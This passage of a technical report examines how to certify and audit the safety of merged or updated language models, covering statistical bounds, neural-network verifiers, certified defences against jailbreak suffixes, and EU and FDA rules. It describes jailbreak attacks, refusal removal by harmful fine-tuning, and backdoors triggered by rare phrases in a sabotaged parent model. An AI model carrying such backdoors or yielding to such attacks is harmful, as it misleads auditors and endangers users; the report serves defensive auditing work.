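PAC-Bayes gives useful bounds at larger distances because it uses tests of the new model. If noised copies of a model 0.071 away fail on 1% of the prompts, their true average failure rate is at most about 13%. A real audit would test only a sample of copies, which widens the margin slightly. With 10,000 new prompts, an ordinary Hoeffding bound has a margin of only 1.2 percentage points at any distance, and it applies to the actual model without noise. PAC-Bayes is therefore worth using only when the same prompts also guided the choice of model.

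The bound can cover a single model if that model comes from a finite list of merges. If the auditor lists 1,000 candidate merges in advance and gives them equal prior probability, the KL term for any one of them is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9. The margin is then 2.8 points, whichever merge the developer picks. Splitting the 5% risk of error equally among 1,000 Hoeffding bounds gives a slightly smaller margin of 2.2 points.

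Researchers have mostly used these bounds to study how well models perform on new data, and it took years to get an error bound below 100%. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy did so in 2017 for a randomised three-layer network on handwritten digits. Later work reached large language models, but one of those bounds applied to a version of Llama 2 quantised to 2 bits, not the original. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a tighter form of the bound for models that grade other models' answers. Auditors often rely on such judges to count failures.

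LoRA makes the problem smaller by training far fewer weights. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a bound that depends on the size of the adapter instead of the whole model, and reports that it is useful for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. With a dataset the size of Alpaca, the bound becomes useless once the adapter's rank (the width of its thin matrices) exceeds 32. The paper states that the bound does not show that every LoRA-adapted model will do well on new data.

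## What stands between these methods and a certificate for a language model?

Certifying a chatbot would require defining "harmful" as a condition on the network's outputs, then proving that no text the model might write meets it. Verifiers can't yet do this for a whole language model even when its weights are fixed, and letting the weights vary makes the problem harder.

### Defining harm

A language model outputs a score for each possible next token. Whether an answer helps someone build a weapon depends on the combined meaning of hundreds of tokens, so auditors have a person or another model judge it. No known set of limits on the scores captures that judgement.

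One way around this is to include the judge in the proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a similar benchmark for images. One network generates a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Verifiers have to prove that the estimate stays close to the request. The proof can still succeed when the picture is bad if the second network wrongly estimates the requested distance from it. A proof that includes a judge model would have the same weakness, and a region of weights contains many models that might produce text the judge misjudges.

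The specification also needs a set of prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length, and that in the worst case a verifier that only runs the model must try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. A fixed list is manageable but covers very little. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a small circuit for closing quotation marks, at GPT-2 scale, on 1,280 listed prompts, and the proof applies only to those prompts. A statistical margin extends a result to new prompts from the same distribution, but attackers can choose prompts from outside it.

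The safeNLP benchmark replaces the list with boxes. It starts with medical queries and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and generates variations of each sentence. It converts each variation into 30 numbers and draws the smallest box around each group of variations. A small classifier must give the right label everywhere in the box. The box contains infinitely many points, but a new paraphrase may still fall outside it.

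### How one token changes the rest

Suppose the model always picks the highest-scoring token. At each step, the verifier has to determine which tokens the models in the region would pick. If its bounds can't show which of the top two tokens scores higher, it must follow both, and each leads to different scores at the next step. Two possible tokens at each of 100 steps give about $10^{30}$ responses.

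A language model's top candidates for the next token may often have close scores. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time. They changed the prompt rather than the weights, but a proof over weights needs the same kind of stability.

If the model samples its tokens at random, almost any response is possible and the certificate has to bound a probability. Suppose no score moves by more than $\eta$ anywhere in the region. The probability of any one token can then grow by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$, because its own term grows by at most $e^{\eta}$ and the total it is divided by shrinks by at most the same factor. For a set $H$ of harmful responses of up to $T$ tokens,

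$$P_{\theta'}(H) \;\le\; e^{2\eta T}\, P_{\theta}(H).$$

We derived this bound ourselves. With $\eta = 0.01$ and 500 tokens, the factor is about 22,000, so a harmful answer that the audited model gives once in a million tries could appear 2.2% of the time. The bound keeps the factor below 2 only if no score moves by more than 0.0007 after any partial response in $H$, including those that no test has produced.

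### Why attention loosens the bounds

In an ordinary layer with fixed weights, the verifier multiplies uncertain values by constants. A transformer's attention layers also multiply uncertain values by each other. Each token produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one's query and the other's key. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and the layer outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by those shares.

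Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain that verifiers usually enclose each product between two planes, although the true surface is curved. Their method combines two possible planes on each side and gives tighter bounds on most tasks. They tested it on small sentiment classifiers and TinyBERT, a compact model, and say transformer verification is at "a very early stage".

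If the weights vary as well, every query and key is a product of an uncertain weight and an uncertain input, so each attention score multiplies four uncertain numbers. If each of the four is within 10% of 1, their product can be anywhere from 0.66 to 1.46.

Softmax then makes each token's share depend on every token's score. If two tokens have equal scores that always rise and fall together by up to 1, each token's share is always 50%. A verifier that keeps only separate limits for the two scores must allow for one rising while the other falls, which gives a range of 12% to 88%.

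*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to calculate the exact worst case that such separate limits allow, and proves that no method using only those limits can do better. The method raised the share of correctly classified images that could be certified from 20% to 78% at one noise level, on a small model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones using 16 image patches as tokens. In the paper's synthetic tests, however, the share certified fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more, and chatbot prompts can contain thousands of tokens.

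Limiting each layer's sensitivity would tighten the bounds, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this forces attention to spread across many tokens when the task requires it to pick out one.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives a good idea of what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

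The largest network in the 2026 benchmarks was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and some of its problems change only one pixel. The vision transformer benchmark used deliberately small models, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 weights. The K2-Horizon "7B" model is about 65 times the size of VGG16 and nearly 120,000 times the size of the larger of these transformers. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe also keep the weights fixed and vary the input, although NNV, the tool in fifth place, can handle varying weights.

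Memory is one limit on the size of network that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard verifiers need all their weight and bound matrices to fit on one graphics chip, and they adapt techniques from model training to split the work across several. This allows larger networks but doesn't tighten loose bounds. Verifiers may also become easier to write. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

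The verifiers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth in the competition and one from the winner. Many of the algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real models round at every step. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

Verifiers have mostly handled language models one piece at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and in one layer of a larger version. Ladner and Althoff also worked on single layers of GPT-2, proving limits on the error of the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret those layers. They say that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

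Their proposed solution is to verify each block of layers separately. The proof for one block shows that its outputs stay inside a box, and the proof for the next block assumes inputs from that box. We can extend this idea to weights by also giving each block $k$ a box of weights, $T_k$, and requiring

$$F_k(h; \theta_k) \in H_k \quad \text{for every } h \in H_{k-1} \text{ and every } \theta_k \in T_k,$$

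where $F_k$ is the block's computation and $H_k$ is its output box. If this holds for every block, it covers every model whose blocks all lie in their weight boxes. Ladner and Althoff haven't yet made the boxes connect even with fixed weights. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the set they used was about five times too small. Letting the weights vary would widen each block's outputs and make the gap larger.

### What researchers have certified over prompts

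Some methods obtain guarantees for language models by adding noise to the prompt instead of analyzing the network's internals. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful. It targets attacks that append a chosen string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. Its original certificate relied on the assumption that any suffix stops working once at least $k$ of its characters change.

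Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with 7 billion weights. The attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but their success rate never fell to zero. The researchers therefore assume only that a suffix with at least $k$ changes still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A copy is then safe with probability at least

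$$\alpha = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\Pr[\text{at least } k \text{ suffix characters change}].$$

In their main example, the method changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix. They set $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and conclude that ten copies are enough for a 95% chance of blocking the attack. We calculate that $\alpha$ is about 0.93 and that even three copies would give a 98.6% chance.

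The weak point is $\varepsilon$, which comes from a curve fitted to known attacks that don't adapt to the defence. The curve also averages over many suffixes. A 5% success rate could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the changes, or that one suffix in twenty survives all of them. In the second case, voting would not stop those suffixes, however many copies the defender used. To cover a region of weights, the 5% limit would have to hold for every model in the region, including against attacks designed for a particular merge.

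Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, randomly hide some of the user's tokens instead, and train the model to work with the incomplete input. On Llama-3-8B, keeping 70% of the tokens reduced the success rate of one strong attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. They also report a certificate against changes to an average of 14.6 tokens.

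That certificate doesn't follow from their proof. Let $\rho$ be the chance that all the changed tokens are hidden. The theorem requires the safe answer to lead the vote by more than $1 - 2\rho$, but the proof only works if the lead is more than $2 - 2\rho$. If the model sees 70% of the tokens, a single changed token is hidden only 30% of the time, so the required lead is 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1. The table shows our calculation of the most changes the corrected condition could cover, next to the reported median and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

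| Tokens the model sees | Reported median changes covered | Most that the corrected condition allows | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9 |

The measured drop in successful attacks doesn't depend on the theorem, so it is still evidence that the defence works against those attacks. But a valid certificate would cover only a few changed tokens, and getting it would make the model much less capable.

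We can combine this method with smoothing over weights. If $p$ is the average safety score with both kinds of noise, then the score is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma) - (1 - \rho)$ after the weights move a distance $r$ and some tokens change. With $p = 0.99$, $\sigma = 0.003$, $r = 0.001$, two changed tokens, and a model that receives 10% of the tokens, this bound is about 0.79. But the shortest fine-tuning distance measured for Qwen2.5-7B was 71 times that $r$.

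### Does a certificate make a model secure?

*Position* argues that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security. Most such certificates prove that a classifier's answer won't change if the input moves by less than some distance, not that the answer is right. An input that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate too, and a classifier that gives the same answer to every input gets a certificate for all of them.

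A region certificate avoids part of this problem because its specification defines which outputs are safe, rather than only requiring them to stay the same. But a model that refuses every request would meet most safety specifications, just as a constant classifier meets the requirement that outputs stay the same. An auditor would also need a specification for usefulness.

The paper also warns that a guarantee against one type of change may offer little protection against another. This applies to weights too, since a ball that allows a moderate change to one weight allows only tiny changes if every weight changes at once.

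*Position* recommends that only trusted people see certificates, because attackers could use them to decide where to search. This advice is hard to follow when teams want to fine-tune inside a shared box, because they need to know its limits. For a model with public weights, keeping the limits secret would probably achieve little anyway, since an attacker can already train the model in any direction.

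The paper answers two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none. The paper accepts this but predicts that the word "guarantee" will make users careless about other defences. The second is that these tools are still for specialists, who understand the limits. The paper replies that the people who rely on a certificate often won't be specialists. We think the first objection is stronger than the paper allows, because a narrow guarantee does rule out some failures, and the paper offers no experiment that measures whether users become careless.

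### Certifying part of the system

A small filter that checks prompts or answers is much easier to certify than the model behind it. The safeNLP classifier has only about 4,000 weights, and its creators suggest using such models to screen inputs to larger systems. As with the certified linear layers on embeddings, a certified box around the filter's weights could also cover later updates, but it would leave out the network that turns text into numbers.

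If developers merge the main model but don't change the filter, any proof about how the filter responds to a given set of inputs remains valid. The filter's measured error rate may no longer apply, because the merged model may write different kinds of text. Anyone who downloads the weights can also run the model without the filter.

Another option is to restrict which weights may change. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. If only the last few blocks have adapters, the activations before them are exact for a given text, so the bounds start to widen later. The verifier still has to bound the attention layers in those blocks and account for every possible continuation.

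A box can also cover both ways of averaging adapters. If every entry of $A$ and $B$ stays within ±0.01, every entry of a rank-8 product $BA$ stays within ±0.0008. A proof for all updates within ±0.0008 therefore covers a merge that averages either the products or the factors. This argument is our own. However, the proof must again cover 16.8 million independent changes. The certificate doesn't cover changes to the weights outside the adapter.

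Developers could also train models to be easier to verify. Ladner and Althoff reduced a proven error limit by about 90% this way, but only for a small network that imitates part of GPT-2. In image classification, such training lowers accuracy. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255 classified 83.5% of images correctly and was proven to withstand those changes on 66.0%. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

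Training with noise on the weights can widen the safety basin without a verifier, but the guarantee from smoothing applies only to the average over noised copies, not to a particular fine-tuned or merged model.

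## What should an auditor accept for a merged or updated model today?

An auditor can accept an existing region certificate for a merged model if its stored weights lie inside the certified region and the rest of the system meets the certificate's assumptions. Otherwise, the auditor has to test the merged model itself.

We found no current rule that requires a region certificate. Regulators decide whether a changed model needs new work based on how much compute the change used, how the model behaves, or whether the developer planned the change in advance.

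| Rule | What it looks at | Does it catch a merge made without training? |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on modifying general-purpose models | Mainly compute | Rarely |
| EU Code of Practice, for the most capable models | Behaviour | Yes, if the effects are material |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A range of change assessed in advance | Yes, if it was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose |
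| US change control plans for medical devices | A range of change approved in advance | Yes, unless the plan covers it |

### Compute: the European Commission's guidelines

The EU AI Act gives the "provider" of a general-purpose model duties such as documenting how it was trained. Someone else who modifies the model can become the provider of the new version. Under the Commission's guidelines, which CMS's *General-purpose AI models* dates to 18 July 2025, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning falls below this threshold and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

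Merging uses far less compute than the compute threshold. Averaging three models with nine billion weights each takes fewer than 50 billion arithmetic operations. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the usual threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, more than 600 billion times what the averaging takes. The guidelines also count the compute used to train the weights that were merged towards the merged model's total. That may include all three fine-tunes, but ordinary fine-tuning uses only a small fraction of the original compute.

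Compute is a poor guide to changes in safety. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples takes very little compute, but it removed most of Llama-2's refusals. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, based on their experience as compliance professionals. They point out that the one-third threshold is only indicative, so a modification that uses little compute could still count as significant. A merge that lost its refusals might therefore make its creator a provider, but we wouldn't rely on this reading because the FAQ presents the threshold as the condition itself.

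If the original provider merges its own checkpoints, the guidelines treat the result as another stage of the same model. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists new deadlines and a ban on apps that create non-consensual sexual images, but no change to the test for modifiers. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a newer Commission FAQ, under which a modifier's duties may depend on how much they changed the model and how much they control the resulting system.

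### Behaviour: the EU Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed rules we found on re-testing. Developers who sign it commit to a full risk assessment before release and lighter tests at chosen points afterwards, such as after a set time or amount of training.

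They must also update their safety report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because its capabilities or tendencies have changed materially. If the cause is a deliberate change they plan to release, they must first finish a new full assessment, though they can reuse any parts of the earlier one that still apply. These requirements apply whether or not the change involved training, so they cover merges.

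The Code asks for less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. For example, the developer doesn't need an independent evaluation of the risk in question. The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small capability gains that don't materially raise the risk.
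- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safety measures, that would materially raise the risk.

These conditions could let an unsafe merge through. A merged model that no longer refused harmful requests but had gained no capabilities could pass the second condition. It would fail the third only if someone had noticed the missing refusals, because that condition concerns known differences. An auditor should therefore ask for refusal tests on the merged model as well as capability benchmarks.

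*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes measuring changes in behaviour directly, by comparing either the two models' capability scores or their answers to individual questions. Comparing answers is more useful for merges, because two models with the same score can fail on different requests. The study leaves policymakers to decide how large a difference makes a model new.

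### Planned changes: high-risk systems and medical devices

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, contain the idea closest to a region certificate. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A system that keeps learning after release can change without a new assessment if the changes stay within what the provider set out and assessed in advance.

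Pacchiardi and colleagues consider whether this could work for general-purpose models. It would need a limit on how far fine-tuning can change behaviour. They knew of no technique that provides one and doubted that one would appear soon. Their doubt still looks reasonable, because certified boxes have so far provided such limits only for small networks and last layers.

These rules will not apply to high-risk uses until December 2027, or to safety components of products until August 2028. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission's AI Office was still working in June 2026 on guidance about substantial modifications.

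The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the maker will test them and their possible effects. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the FDA's guidelines allow planned updates only if the maker can show in advance that they are safe. A region certificate could be part of that evidence. A plan that covers only retraining on new data would not automatically cover a merge.

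### Developers' own policies

AI companies also have their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model evaluation organisation METR, finds that these policies rely on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. Developers commit to testing whether a model is approaching a threshold and to adding protections if it is. A merge that makes a model less safe without making it more capable might not trigger any of these commitments.

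For some large developers, the Code fills part of this gap. Endal and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral among those that have committed to it. In the Code, "model" includes versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safety measures, and developers must describe in their safety reports how the released versions differ in risk.

An auditor should still ask which file the developer tested. For instance, a safety result for K2-Horizon's full-precision models doesn't automatically apply to their quantised builds.

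### What a region certificate should contain

The table shows what a certificate could look like for a small safety filter, a linear layer that labels text embeddings as harmful or harmless. (The example is our own.)

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Region | A lower and upper limit for each of the filter's 4,097 weights |
| Specification | The filter misses at most 5% of harmful requests |
| Data | 10,000 harmful requests, drawn at random from last month's traffic after the developer fixed the region |
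| Result and confidence | At most 3.4% missed on the sample, plus a margin of 1.5 points, with 99% confidence |
| Kind of claim | Every filter in the region, on average over requests |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit weights and arithmetic, with an allowance for rounding |
| Outside the weights | The exact embedding model, tokenizer, text format and decision threshold |
| Method | Interval bounds, with the software version and a link to the code |

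Guarantees differ in whether they cover every model in the region and in whether they hold for every input or only on average over inputs.

An auditor should check the data as carefully as the proof. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that a certificate based on a single test input could cover a huge region and still mean almost nothing, so the margin for sample size is essential. Their margins also require independent random draws, so the developer can't replace the sample with a hand-picked set of difficult cases. If the penalty has no upper limit, as with some training losses, they cap it. The alternative is a normal approximation, which works well for large samples but isn't a strict guarantee.

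Rounding matters most when a score is close to the decision threshold. If rounding can change the filter's score by up to 0.001, the auditor should count a request as certified only if its score clears the threshold by more than 0.001.

The parts of a model outside its weights, such as the system prompt and vocabulary, are easy to overlook in a merge because the parents may not share them. Changing the system prompt alone can make a model much less safe. If one parent has extra tokens in its vocabulary, some of its weight matrices will be larger than the base model's, and the certified region sets no limits on the extra entries.

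A certificate of this kind would fit well into the Code. Developers who sign it must list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would stop holding. They could list a weight leaving the certified region, which a computer can check. The Code also includes techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" among its examples of safety measures. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a developer could write the limits into its terms of use for people who fine-tune the model.

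### A worked example: merging three fine-tunes

Suppose that a company has fine-tuned one nine-billion-weight chat model three times, for law, medicine and customer service, and wants to release the equal average. The company and its auditor agree on a specification: with a fixed system prompt, the model may give harmful answers to at most 2% of requests from an agreed source, with 95% confidence. (The procedure and calculations below are our own.)

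The auditor first confirms that the three models have the same base, tokenizer and chat template, and records the merging rule. All later checks use the exact file the company will release, after any rounding or quantisation.

**If the parents share a certified region,** the auditor checks whether each merged weight is within its limits. If all of them are, the company can claim that every model in the region meets the specification, including this merge and any later one that passes the same check. A few hundred test requests are still worth running to catch mistakes such as a wrong template, and the merge needs separate tests for anything the specification leaves out, such as the quality of its legal advice. For now, this is realistic only for a last layer or a separate filter.

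If the parents are trusted but share no region, the company can make a claim only about the finished merge. The auditor tests the merge on 1,000 new requests that were not used to choose it, and passes it if it gives at most 12 harmful answers. The cutoff of 12 comes from the Clopper-Pearson bound, because the Hoeffding margin is too wide to prove a 2% limit on the rate of harmful answers. People should check the automated judge's decisions, including a sample of the answers it marked as safe.

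The auditor should also run four other tests:

- Give the same requests to the parents, and look for any that all three handled safely but the merge did not.
- Attack the merge with prompts adapted to it.
- Send it harmless requests to check that it doesn't refuse too many.
- Compare its hazardous knowledge with that of the parents and the base.

If the company wants to choose the proportions later, it can list the candidate merges before the auditor draws the requests. With 36 candidates, spaced in steps of one seventh, a candidate passes if it gives at most 7 harmful answers to the 1,000 requests, and the company can release any that pass. The result doesn't cover the merges in between, though a search for the worst mixture may find unsafe ones.

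If one parent comes from an unknown source, safety tests of the parents give no useful assurance about the merge, because the unknown parent may have been deliberately sabotaged. The auditor can still measure the merge's failure rate on ordinary requests, but a low rate is little evidence against sabotage. Suppose the merge misbehaves only when a request contains a secret phrase that appears in one request in a million. A test of 1,000 requests then has about a 0.1% chance of including the phrase.

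Even a model inside a certified region can have a backdoor. If the region's specification allows failures on 2% of requests, the model could fail on all requests that contain a rare trigger phrase. Ruling this out requires a specification that holds for every input in a set, and the guarantee then covers only the inputs in that set.

The simplest solution is to leave the unknown parent out. If the company insists on using it, the auditor should treat the merge as a new model and also test a merge of the two trusted parents for comparison. The company should take the tokenizer, template and any code from the base model, not from the unknown parent.

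### When to repeat the full evaluation

By a full evaluation, we mean all the safety tests that the developer ran on the base model, including attacks by human testers and, if the weights will be public, attempts to remove its safety training. The auditor should ask for one if any of these apply:

- A parent comes from an unknown source, and no certificate rules out failures on every input of concern.
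- The merge fails the agreed test, or is clearly less safe than all its parents on any other test.
- It has more hazardous knowledge or skill than the base and all the parents, by more than the tests' margin of error.
- The company gives it new tools or a new kind of user.

Smaller changes, such as quantising the model again or editing the system prompt, need less evidence. Repeating the 1,000-request test and the adapted attacks is a reasonable minimum, unless a certificate already covers the change. If the merged model fails and the company changes the merge proportions or adds safety training to fix it, the auditor has to draw new requests, because the old ones have now influenced the model.
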